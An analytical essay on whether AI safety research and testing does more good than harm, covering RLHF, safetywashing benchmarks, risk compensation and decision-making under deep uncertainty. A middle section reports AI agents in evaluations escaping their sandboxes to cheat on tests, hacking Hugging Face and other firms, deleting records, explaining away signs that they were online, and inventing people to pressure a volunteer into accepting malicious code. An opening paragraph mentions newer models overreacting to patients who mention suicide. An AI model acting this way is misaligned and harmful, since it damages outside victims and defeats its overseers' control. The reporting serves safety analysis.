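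One reader of the post, who builds health care software, said the software was stuck on older AI models because the newer ones overreacted whenever a patient mentioned suicide. One complaint can't show that the newer models do more harm than good. But a developer who counted only the dangerous answers a model refused to give would record the newer models as an improvement and miss any patients who got worse help.

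## How large the side effects of technical research and testing are

Even without randomised trials, people can look for specific side effects of safety work and try to estimate their size. One much-disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research and then helped make chatbots a commercial success.

### Feedback training and ChatGPT

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same question. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

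1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In a simpler method, supervised learning, people write good answers for the chatbot to imitate.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for humans to judge its actions and train it on their judgments. He stood by that reasoning in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but denied that RLHF research is automatically beneficial.

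Oliver Habryka objected that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal and that training on good dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. He thought the public would eventually have found out what language models could do, probably when GPT-4 came out.

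Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Another reader guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka relied on that guess to conclude that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. If the guess was wrong, the episode provides little evidence about RLHF.

Habryka and Christiano also estimated how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of AGI. Habryka thought its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, and he put total AI investment at the time at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano accepted that a 2% to 5% increase was plausible, and estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and saw a small chance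 that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so on his figures RLHF took at least four to eight weeks off the time left to prepare. On Christiano's figures it took off much less than one to four weeks, because a substitute would have done nearly as well. If each year of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the earlier example, losing four weeks raises that chance by about 0.08 points and losing 16 weeks raises it by about 0.3. RLHF did good overall if its safety benefit was larger than that, but neither man estimated that benefit. Both also made their guesses in early 2023, before anyone could see how far the race would go.

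Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. He added that people used to defend working on RLHF partly by saying it might not happen without them. The same reasoning has to apply to the harms as well as the benefits. If other people would soon have developed RLHF, its inventors did little to speed up AI or to make it safer.

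Habryka worried about the number of companies in the race as well as its speed, because he considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing leaders and expected their involvement to make regulation harder. Another participant thought that large companies might welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals, and that disruptive products could make the public more willing to regulate AI. An estimate of how many weeks the race sped up does not include these effects on who competes and how AI is regulated.

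Christiano thought the case against safety-minded people helping to train language models at all was better than the case against RLHF in particular. He also admitted that more ambitious methods needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches better suited to small models. That is a reason to think the RLHF work had little benefit, rather than that it did harm.

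### Safety gains that come with capability gains

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) describe how a researcher trying to improve a model's score on a safety test may make the model safer without making it better at ordinary tasks, or may improve both. The improvement at ordinary tasks is a capabilities externality, and its effect on safety is mixed because a more intelligent model makes fewer blunders but can also do more damage.

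One of their examples is training on people's preferences. Users prefer smarter answers, so a model that learns to please them becomes more capable. Another is truthfulness, because a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts. They advise researchers who want a clearer safety gain to work on honesty or on calibration, which means a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

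They recommend measuring both effects and improving what they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. Suppose a method raises a model's safety score by 6 points and its capability score by 2, a ratio of three to one. If a point of safety does s units of good and a point of capability does c units of harm, then

net effect = 6s − 2c

The method does net harm if c is more than three times s. Nobody knows either value, so the ratio can't show whether the method does more good than harm. The ratio can help someone choose between two methods if both are measured with the same tests.

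Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether, which they think is practical. In their example, researchers improved a model's ability to recognise unusual inputs without making it noticeably more accurate at its main task. They reject the argument, which Amodei had used at OpenAI, that safety researchers must build more capable systems in order to study them. They say that plenty of neglected problems can be studied without building such systems, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway.

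The drawback of the cautious rule is that companies have less reason to adopt a safety method that doesn't improve their products. Such a method may have no users unless it is very cheap or a law requires it.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also co-wrote, examines how closely safety tests track general ability. The researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

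| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
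| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round its rules | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". The choice of scoring formula can affect the correlation as much as the subject being tested. On one set of questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation.

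These results are a reason to lower estimates of what some safety research has achieved. If a larger model would have scored just as well on TruthfulQA, a team that raised the score has not shown that it made AI safer than it would otherwise have been. But the results don't show that the team made AI more capable, either. The study compared finished models with one another, and measuring a capabilities externality requires comparing the same model before and after a safety method is applied.

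Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test measures anything useful. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, such as efforts to understand how models work inside. With only 26 models, a correlation of 33% is statistically compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 64%. The models are also much weaker than today's.

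More recent tests support the finding that greater ability doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Anthropic (2026) recreated in simulation a security test in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain much of the improvement, because adding exercises meant to teach good behaviour reduced one of the underlying faults on a separate test. If so, this safety work brought a benefit that greater capability alone would not have. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

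### Tests that harmed outsiders

Before releasing a model, developers test how dangerous it could be, often switching off some safeguards to see what it can do. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

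The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had some warning, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant that behaviour was, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had monitoring software but wasn't using it on these tests. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be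 revoked and found that they already had been.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. Outsiders have had less chance to check the account of the warnings in May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to review only the events of 7 to 13 July.

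Two days after OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the breach, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three organisations. One model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

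Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic's first account was also too reassuring. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also disclosed that one model had deleted some of a company's records, and that the first search had missed an incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

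The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet across ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer or another human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem.

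AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI's 8% failure rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.004%, partly because AISI gave its agents access deliberately, while Anthropic's figure is a share of all the runs in which a model might have had access.

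These tests count as safety work in the sense used here because all three organisations ran them to find out how dangerous the models were, and the two companies also used the results to choose safeguards. Training a model to be better at hacking would not count, nor would a test that a company runs only to advertise its product. Safety testing only partly explains OpenAI's case. It gave the agents an opportunity and a motive to attack Hugging Face, but they had already begun sending unauthorised messages in May, during ordinary training.

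### How much the warning was worth

The incidents led to more caution. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for its partners, and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It also called for the industry to adopt a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and transcripts.

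Let D be the damage the incidents did, W the value of the changes that followed, and a the share of those changes that would have happened anyway. Leaving aside what the tests were meant to find out,

net effect = (1 − a)W − D

If D is 10 and W is 30, the incidents did more good than harm as long as a is below two thirds.

There is evidence that a is low. OpenAI continued its tests after its staff saw the signs in May, when no outsider had been harmed. The breach in July led OpenAI to stop the tests and Anthropic to look for similar incidents. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar noted in a letter that Anthropic's earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

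But some of the changes were already under way. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month to repair faulty ones, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its next model, Astra. A well-sealed, properly monitored test might have revealed the same behaviour without any victims, although the events of May suggest that the company might not have reacted as strongly.

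W is harder to judge because people disagree about whether some of the changes are good. Someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare will count a pause in training as a benefit, while Marc Andreessen, who argues that people will die if AI is delayed, would count it as a harm. Publicity could also help or harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the companies' admissions were a stunt to show off powerful new tools. Nothing in the companies' reports supports that suspicion, but such a story could impress investors even if nobody meant it as an advertisement.

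For someone who worries mainly about extinction, W will probably outweigh D. Suppose a disaster would kill eight billion people. If the changes lowered its probability by one in a hundred million, they would save 80 lives in expectation, but if the publicity sped up the race enough to raise the probability by the same amount, it would cause 80 deaths in expectation. Someone who counts only the harm to the organisations involved will reach a simpler verdict, because Hugging Face and the other victims never agreed to take part in a test.

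### When safeguards encourage more risk

The pauses also show that AI companies change their plans when they learn that a model is more dangerous than they thought, so they may become less careful when they learn that a model is safer than they thought. This is risk compensation, as in the first section's example of a company that releases a model more often because it is safer.

How much a safeguard reduces accidents depends on how many more releases the company makes in response to the lower risk. Suppose the number of releases is proportional to p^−ε, where p is the risk of an accident per release and ε measures how strongly the company responds to changes in that risk. Expected accidents are then proportional to p^(1−ε). The table shows the effect of a safeguard that halves the risk per release.

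| Strength of response (ε) | Releases | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | down 50% |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubled | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

A company that pays no attention to accidents has an ε of zero, so it won't become more reckless when a safeguard becomes available. The response should be strongest at careful companies, particularly those that hold back any model above a fixed level of risk. Suppose the limit is 1% and a new model's risk is 2%. The company keeps the model in the laboratory, where it puts the public at little risk. A safeguard that halves the risk lets the company release the model, and the public then faces a 1% risk instead of very little. The release may still be worthwhile, because the public also gets the model's benefits.

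Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety features by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out the lives saved. Later research on seat-belt laws generally found a much smaller response, or none. Drivers are also a poor model for AI companies, which may have hundreds of people whose job is to turn safety improvements into earlier releases.

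The evidence in AI is a few suggestive cases. In one, AISI didn't tell its agents to stay off the internet or leave real people alone, partly because those instructions didn't seem clearly necessary for models with alignment training. This looks like risk compensation, since success in one kind of safety work made another precaution seem less important. It could also be an ordinary oversight that people explained afterwards.

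The companies made a more deliberate trade in their tests, switching off some safeguards because they believed the isolated environment would contain the models. That is reasonable if the isolation works, but people can be wrong about whether a protection is working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Nobody has shown that the contractors or the company took more risks as a result. But if a company wrongly believes that a safeguard has halved a 2% risk of an accident per release, and so doubles its releases from ten to twenty, the chance of at least one accident rises from 18% to 33%.

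In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika thought false security was mostly a problem for the future, because many companies had no credible safety effort. That reason has weakened as companies have hired safety teams and published safety policies.

A company could measure the response among its own customers. To test a new safeguard for an AI agent that writes software, it could randomly divide customers into four groups and give the safeguard to two of them. It would tell one group with the safeguard and one without it that stronger protection is being tested, then explain the experiment to everyone afterwards. If customers who heard about the protection let the agent work unsupervised for longer, the difference would show how much they were compensating. The company would also have to count total accidents, not only accidents per hour. If the safeguard cuts accidents from 2 to 1 per 1,000 hours but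 unsupervised use rises from 100,000 to 150,000 hours, accidents fall from 200 to 150 instead of to 100, which is half the expected reduction.

Decisions about releasing a new model are too rare for an experiment like this. Before a safety test, companies could instead write down when they plan to release the model, what they will allow it to do and how closely they will monitor it. Someone could then compare those plans with what the companies did after good and bad results. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be well placed to keep these records if the companies let them see the plans in advance.

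## Whether effects nobody has considered cancel out

Researchers can measure a side effect only after someone has thought of it. Safety work presumably has many effects that nobody has thought of, and together they could outweigh everything in an estimate. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote with Greaves about AI risk, responds to this worry in a passage DiGiovanni quotes. He accepts that any action may do great harm over the coming thousands of years by changing who gets born, but says that this chance "cancels out against the chance of actually doing even more good than you expected", so people can go back to the effects they can estimate.

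To see what this achieves, take a project with a known benefit of 1 unit and n unknown effects. Each unknown effect follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and none of them depends on the others. The total then has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √n, so

chance that the project helps overall = Φ(1 ÷ √n)

where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier to judge whether doubling the field would help. The chance is 69% with 4 unknown effects, 58% with 25 and 52% with 400, but the expected value is 1 unit every time. If MacAskill is right, unknown effects give nobody a reason to lower a project's expected value, however many there are. They are still a reason to doubt that the project will help.

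Effects nobody has considered cancel out in the estimate, but Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, expects their actual balance to be much larger than the short-run effects. In the example, the net good or harm from 400 unknown effects averages about 16 units, compared with a known benefit of 1.

The estimate stays at 1 only if the average unknown effect is zero. The table shows how the estimate changes if the average is instead a hundredth of a unit of harm.

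| Unknown effects | Chance of helping (average 0) | Expected value (average 0) | Chance of helping (average −0.01) | Expected value (average −0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | +1 | 68% | +0.96 |
| 25 | 58% | +1 | 56% | +0.75 |
| 400 | 52% | +1 | 44% | −3 |

If the unknown effects average −0.01 and there are more than 100 of them, the project is harmful in expectation. Nobody could detect such a small average from experience, because they would need nearly 80,000 perfectly measured effects to have a good chance of distinguishing it from zero.

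The reply therefore needs a positive reason to think the effects balance. Greaves gave one for effects on who gets born, and MacAskill's remark was about those effects too. It is less clear that the reply covers how companies and governments react, since they may respond to many safety projects in the same way.

### How one discovery changes the rest

DiGiovanni answers that people who don't know whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance can't assume that they cancel out exactly. One of his reasons is that discovering a new consideration should change what people expect of the ones they haven't discovered. Suppose the team behind the instruction-following method realises that a government could use obedient AI to crush its opponents. The team has learned that it was ignoring politics, so it may well suspect it has missed other political effects too.

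Even a small change in that expectation can matter. Suppose the team thinks its 400 unknown effects share a single average, which it puts at zero, give or take 0.1. It then discovers that one of the effects does 2 units of harm. By the shrinkage formula used earlier to correct estimates, it should lower its estimate of the shared average by

2 × 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.02

This applies to each of the 399 other effects, so it removes 7.9 units in total. The project's expected value falls from +1 to −8.9, although the effect the team discovered was worth only −2.

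The original estimate wasn't a mistake, though, because the team was just as likely to discover an effect worth +2. That would have raised the expected value to +10.9, and the average of the two results is still +1. Someone who knows nothing about the unknown effects can treat them as balanced until the first discovery. But nobody in AI safety is still in that position, because people have already found many ways in which safety work could help or backfire. It would be a coincidence if these discoveries left the remaining effects exactly balanced.

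How much we should learn from a discovery depends on how someone made it. Schmied was looking for downsides when he wrote his list, so it isn't surprising that he found some. DiGiovanni's other reason is that the considerations people notice are a biased sample in general.

A team might have thought of 12 benefits and 9 harms of a project, all the same size. If its members are enthusiasts who notice 60% of benefits but only 30% of harms, the project really has 20 benefits and 30 harms. If they are worriers who notice 30% of benefits and 60% of harms, it has 40 benefits and 15 harms. The same list therefore suggests a harmful project in the first case and a beneficial one in the second.

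### Whether people can correct for the bias

Robi Rahman, commenting on DiGiovanni's 2026 post, called this "great news". He argued that if people know which way their estimates are biased, they can correct them and act on the result, so they aren't clueless. DiGiovanni replied that he wasn't claiming to know the direction. He said the evidence suggests several directions, so the overall correction is ambiguous. He considers that quite different from having no reason to make a correction.

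Rahman is right about a team that knows it consists of enthusiasts, since that team can calculate that only 40% of the project's effects are good. DiGiovanni has in mind a team with evidence for both descriptions, because its members like the project enough to work on it but chose a field for people who worry. If they weight the descriptions equally, they will estimate that about 56% of the effects are good, but DiGiovanni would ask why the weights should be equal.

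But the team may not need exact weights. Its estimate falls below one half only if it is more than about 69% sure that its members are enthusiasts. If they can agree that they are less sure than that, they know the estimate is above one half without agreeing on a number. DiGiovanni's reply is strongest when people can't say which side of such a threshold they are on.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this kind of problem as difficult in the ordinary way. Its author is often deeply uncertain about hard empirical questions, but doesn't usually doubt that other people could reasonably reach a conclusion, depending on what they know. On this view, the team may just need to keep thinking. But DiGiovanni believes more thinking won't settle the weights unless it also turns up much better evidence.

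Someone who doesn't assume that unconsidered effects cancel exactly can still extrapolate from known effects. Schmied is sympathetic to this approach. He defended his guess about simulations by saying it is hard to think of motives that would make a good outcome here bad for whoever runs the simulation. DiGiovanni objected that the motives people can think of are a tiny and biased sample, and Schmied answered that we know more than that.

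In *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today*, a 2022 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, MacAskill also suggested that if an option looks good in nearly every future people can foresee, one can perhaps infer that it will also be good in futures they can't. His example was reducing the risk of war between great powers.

Extrapolating from foreseen effects to unforeseen ones can favour a different project than assuming that the unforeseen ones cancel out. Suppose the futures people can foresee have a total probability of 10%, and in those futures a narrowly targeted project is worth 20 units on average and a broad one is worth 5. If the effects in all other futures cancel out, the narrow project has the higher expected value, at 2 units against 0.5. But if the broad project keeps half its benefit in the unforeseen futures and the narrow one is worth nothing there, the broad project's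 expected value is 2.75 units and the narrow one's is still 2. Anyone who claims that the unknown effects "don't matter" therefore has to specify which of these assumptions they are making.

### Considerations that reverse the verdict

Nick Bostrom's talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014) defines a crucial consideration as an idea or fact that, if taken into account, would overturn one's conclusions about where to direct one's efforts. The talk gives the example of a hiker who is working out exactly which direction to take and how much water to carry. She then notices that her compass needle has come loose, which makes all her careful adjustments worthless.

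He uses the term "deliberation ladder" for a series of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions. One of his examples is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. He took parts of this example from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*.

| Consideration | Verdict | Who argued it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it | Bostrom |
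| Terrorists or armies could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it | Bostrom |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. | Fund it | Bostrom |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Add no funding | Bostrom |
| Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer, which leaves more time. | Fund it immediately | Bostrom, crediting Drexler with the point about preparation |
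| Superintelligent AI or universal surveillance could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first, but nanotechnology wouldn't remove the dangers of AI. | Oppose extra funding | Bostrom |
| Opponents would make enemies of the scientists, whom they could otherwise persuade to add safeguards. | Don't oppose it | Bostrom, crediting Drexler with the point about making enemies |

Bostrom saw no clear reason to think the ladder ended there. Later in the talk, he said he would tentatively prefer slower progress in nanotechnology. That is compatible with the last step, because someone can want less of a technology and still think it unwise to campaign against it.

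He thought the same pattern of argument could fit other technologies, and the middle steps of the ladder closely resemble the reasoning that drew safety-minded people into AI companies. Ngo in effect complains that people making such arguments stopped looking for further considerations once they reached a conclusion they liked.

Even a tiny improvement can look doubtful when its indirect effects are considered. Bostrom imagined an administrator who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department so that nobody has to type in every address. He said the main effect might be to speed up AI slightly, in which case she has probably made the world worse in expectation. He tentatively guessed that AI should arrive a little later than it otherwise would.

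### Whether past reversals predict more

DiGiovanni thinks effective altruists have discovered so many sign-reversing considerations that they are probably unaware of more. Bostrom's explanation for these reversals supports this view. He said that billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, but hardly anyone has experience of trying to improve the whole future. He also suggested that people had only recently found some of the tools for thinking about such questions and hadn't finished using them.

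But a deliberation ladder is a poor guide to how often reversals happen, because it includes only the considerations that changed the verdict. The nanotechnology ladder has six reversals. If another 60 arguments about nanotechnology had left the verdict unchanged, only about one argument in eleven would have reversed it. These reversals are also steps in an argument, and there is no sign that any funder changed course six times.

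People can also make a major change in their view of some work without concluding that it is harmful. MacAskill recalled in the podcast that people concerned with existential risk used to regard nanotechnology as the biggest danger, and that very few now do. Work on nanotechnology safety may have turned out to matter less than they expected without being harmful.

A simple model shows what a known rate of reversal would imply. Suppose that m more considerations will come to light, and that each has a probability r of reversing the verdict, whatever the others do. The present verdict will still stand at the end if the number of reversals is even, which has a probability of

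(1 + (1 − 2r)^m) ÷ 2

If each new consideration has a 10% chance of reversing the verdict on a project, the current verdict has a 76% chance of matching the final one when three considerations are still to come, and a 55% chance when ten are. The chance never falls below 50%, however many there are. A record of reversals is therefore a reason to move towards even odds, but not to think that a project that now looks good is more likely to be harmful than good.

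The model also explains Bostrom's advice that people who meet a powerful new argument should remember that new crucial considerations turn up every once in a while, and change their expected values by less than they would at first. Suppose a project looks worth +10 and ten considerations are still to come, each with a 10% chance of reversing the sign of its value. Its expected value is 10 × 0.8¹⁰, or about +1.1. If the next consideration reverses the sign, the project will look as if it is worth −10, but its expected value will be about −1.3. The person should therefore lower their expected value by only about 2.4 units, even though the project's apparent value has fallen by 20.

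Nobody knows r or m for AI safety. DiGiovanni's summary of existing criticisms includes Ngo's objection that people also overlook possibilities in fairly simple real-world decisions, where they presumably aren't clueless. DiGiovanni answers that attempts to improve the whole future have a worse history of reversals. He suggests comparing forecasting methods across fields where crucial considerations have turned up at different rates, to see which methods still work when reversals are common. This test would be useful, but it could only include fields in which people eventually learn the right answer.

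### Beliefs that should already have moved

A rational person can't expect her own belief to move in a known direction. Suppose a funder is about to read a review of a project, and the review will be either favourable or unfavourable. Her present confidence that the project helps must equal

(chance of a favourable review × her confidence after one) + (chance of an unfavourable review × her confidence after one)

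If she is 60% confident now but knows that either review would leave her at 50%, she should lower her confidence to 50% before she opens the envelope.

She can think her confidence will probably fall without breaking the rule, because the rule is about the average. If there is an 80% chance that the review will lower her confidence to 50% and a 20% chance that it will make her certain the project helps, the average is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%, so she is right to be 60% confident now.

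Karnofsky expects that as people learn more, the odds that a project helps will look more like "50+ε%". If he expects his own odds to end up there, they should already be there, and his remark that the odds are "worse than 51/49" suggests that they more or less are. If he thinks other people are overconfident, he can still predict that their odds will fall.

In the podcast, MacAskill described a person who calculates that one cause is ten times better than another, remembers that such calculations are usually too optimistic, and cuts the figure to five. He asked whether the person should then cut it again, and keep going forever. MacAskill thought that the person should probably make the correction only once. This follows from the rule if the first cut was large enough that the person no longer expects the next piece of evidence to lower the figure on average.

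Discovering that an effect exists can justify moving closer to even odds. In the example at the start, a team that knows of 4 effects with uncertain outcomes is 69% confident that its project helps. If it discovers that there are 400 such effects, its confidence drops to 52%.

Learning how the effects turn out usually moves people away from even odds. Once the team knows the outcome of 200 of its 400 effects, its confidence is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. On average it will be about 25 percentage points from 50%, compared with 2 points before. When the team knows all 400 outcomes, it will be certain one way or the other. At either stage, the average of its possible beliefs is still 52%, as the rule requires.

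This fits a remark by the safety researcher Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni also quotes. Someone who doesn't know what surprises are coming, and has no reason to think they will make an event more or less likely, should not change her confidence that it will happen. But she should expect that confidence to move further in future, either up or down.

Discovering new effects can't lower a rational person's confidence on average either. If the team thinks it equally likely that there are 4 uncertain effects or 400, it should be about 61% confident at the start, and learning the true number will either raise that to 69% or lower it to 52%. Its confidence will keep falling only if it starts by assuming that the effects it can picture are the only ones. Karnofsky seems to have meant this mistake when he spoke of considerations "that one should have had in one's head".

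People who work on AI safety hear about new ways a project could backfire much more often than they find out whether it did. If they started by counting only the effects they knew about, their estimate of the chance that their work does good could move towards 50% for years without bringing them closer to knowing whether it does.

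## Whether every choice needs a single best estimate

Someone whose confidence has moved towards 50% still has a number to act on. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence on safety work supports no single number, only a range from harmful to beneficial. Many of his critics reply that anyone who wants to decide well has to settle on a single number.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for essays against his argument. It drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026), and several of the best sharpen objections that philosophers and forecasters had already made.

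### From a range of probabilities to incomparable options

The philosopher Adam Elga opens *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. He asks how confident an onlooker should be that the next thing will be toothpaste. An exact answer such as 37% seems made up. Defenders of imprecise credences would let the onlooker hold a range instead, such as 10% to 80%.

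Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if the next thing is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. If the probability of toothpaste is p, then

expected value = 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

At 80% the bet is worth $10 on average, and at 10% it is worth −$7.50. Under the maximality rule described earlier, one option is better only if it is worth more on average at every probability in the range, so accepting and declining are incomparable.

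Accepting and declining the bet aren't equally good either. If they were, raising the prize from $15 to $16 would make accepting the better choice. But at a 10% chance of winning, the bet would still lose $7.40 on average. The prize would have to exceed $90 for accepting to be better at every probability in the range.

The same test works on ordinary choices. A researcher may be unable to choose between a job at an AI company and one at a government institute, even if either employer adds $100 a year to its offer. That rules out her valuing the jobs exactly equally. But it doesn't show whether the jobs are incomparable or whether she prefers one by more than $100 a year and hasn't yet discovered which. DiGiovanni claims that when people compare effects on the whole future there is nothing to discover, because no amount of thought about the present evidence would pick out one value.

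### Having to choose anyway

Nate Soares grants that people can't generate precise credences, but says that "we still have to cash out our uncertainty" when we act. Waiting and gathering information are choices too. He imagines a game in which a player with a gun to his head must pick an exact minute. The player may hate having to be so precise, but he should still pick as well as he can.

DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason for the choice. The researcher with two offers will accept one by Friday, perhaps because it is closer to her parents. An economist could infer a number from her decision, but it would describe her behaviour, not which job does the world more good. DiGiovanni has the better argument here. Soares's remark is still a fair objection to treating inaction as a neutral default, but DiGiovanni doesn't treat it that way.

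Soares and Greaves have also suggested that people resist exact numbers because making them up is uncomfortable. DiGiovanni says he objects because the numbers are arbitrary, and someone who writes down +3 has no more reason for it than for −2. The distinction is fair, but it only helps him where the evidence is too poor to favor one number over the other.

One shortlisted entry, Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), starts from the more practical thought that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we may as well assume it is wrong. Crisford concedes that DiGiovanni has a convincing answer, which is that honesty and compassion can still give people reasons to act. Ignoring the argument could therefore lead someone to break a promise because of a made-up estimate of the far future.

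### Whether exact numbers lead to better decisions

Gregory Lewis thinks people make better decisions when they try to maximise expected value with precise numbers. Carl Shulman rejects imprecise credences because "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions".

Good evidence supports the part about predictions. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to about the precision of phrases such as "likely". Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. For example, if a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, while one who rounds to 50% has an error of 0.25.

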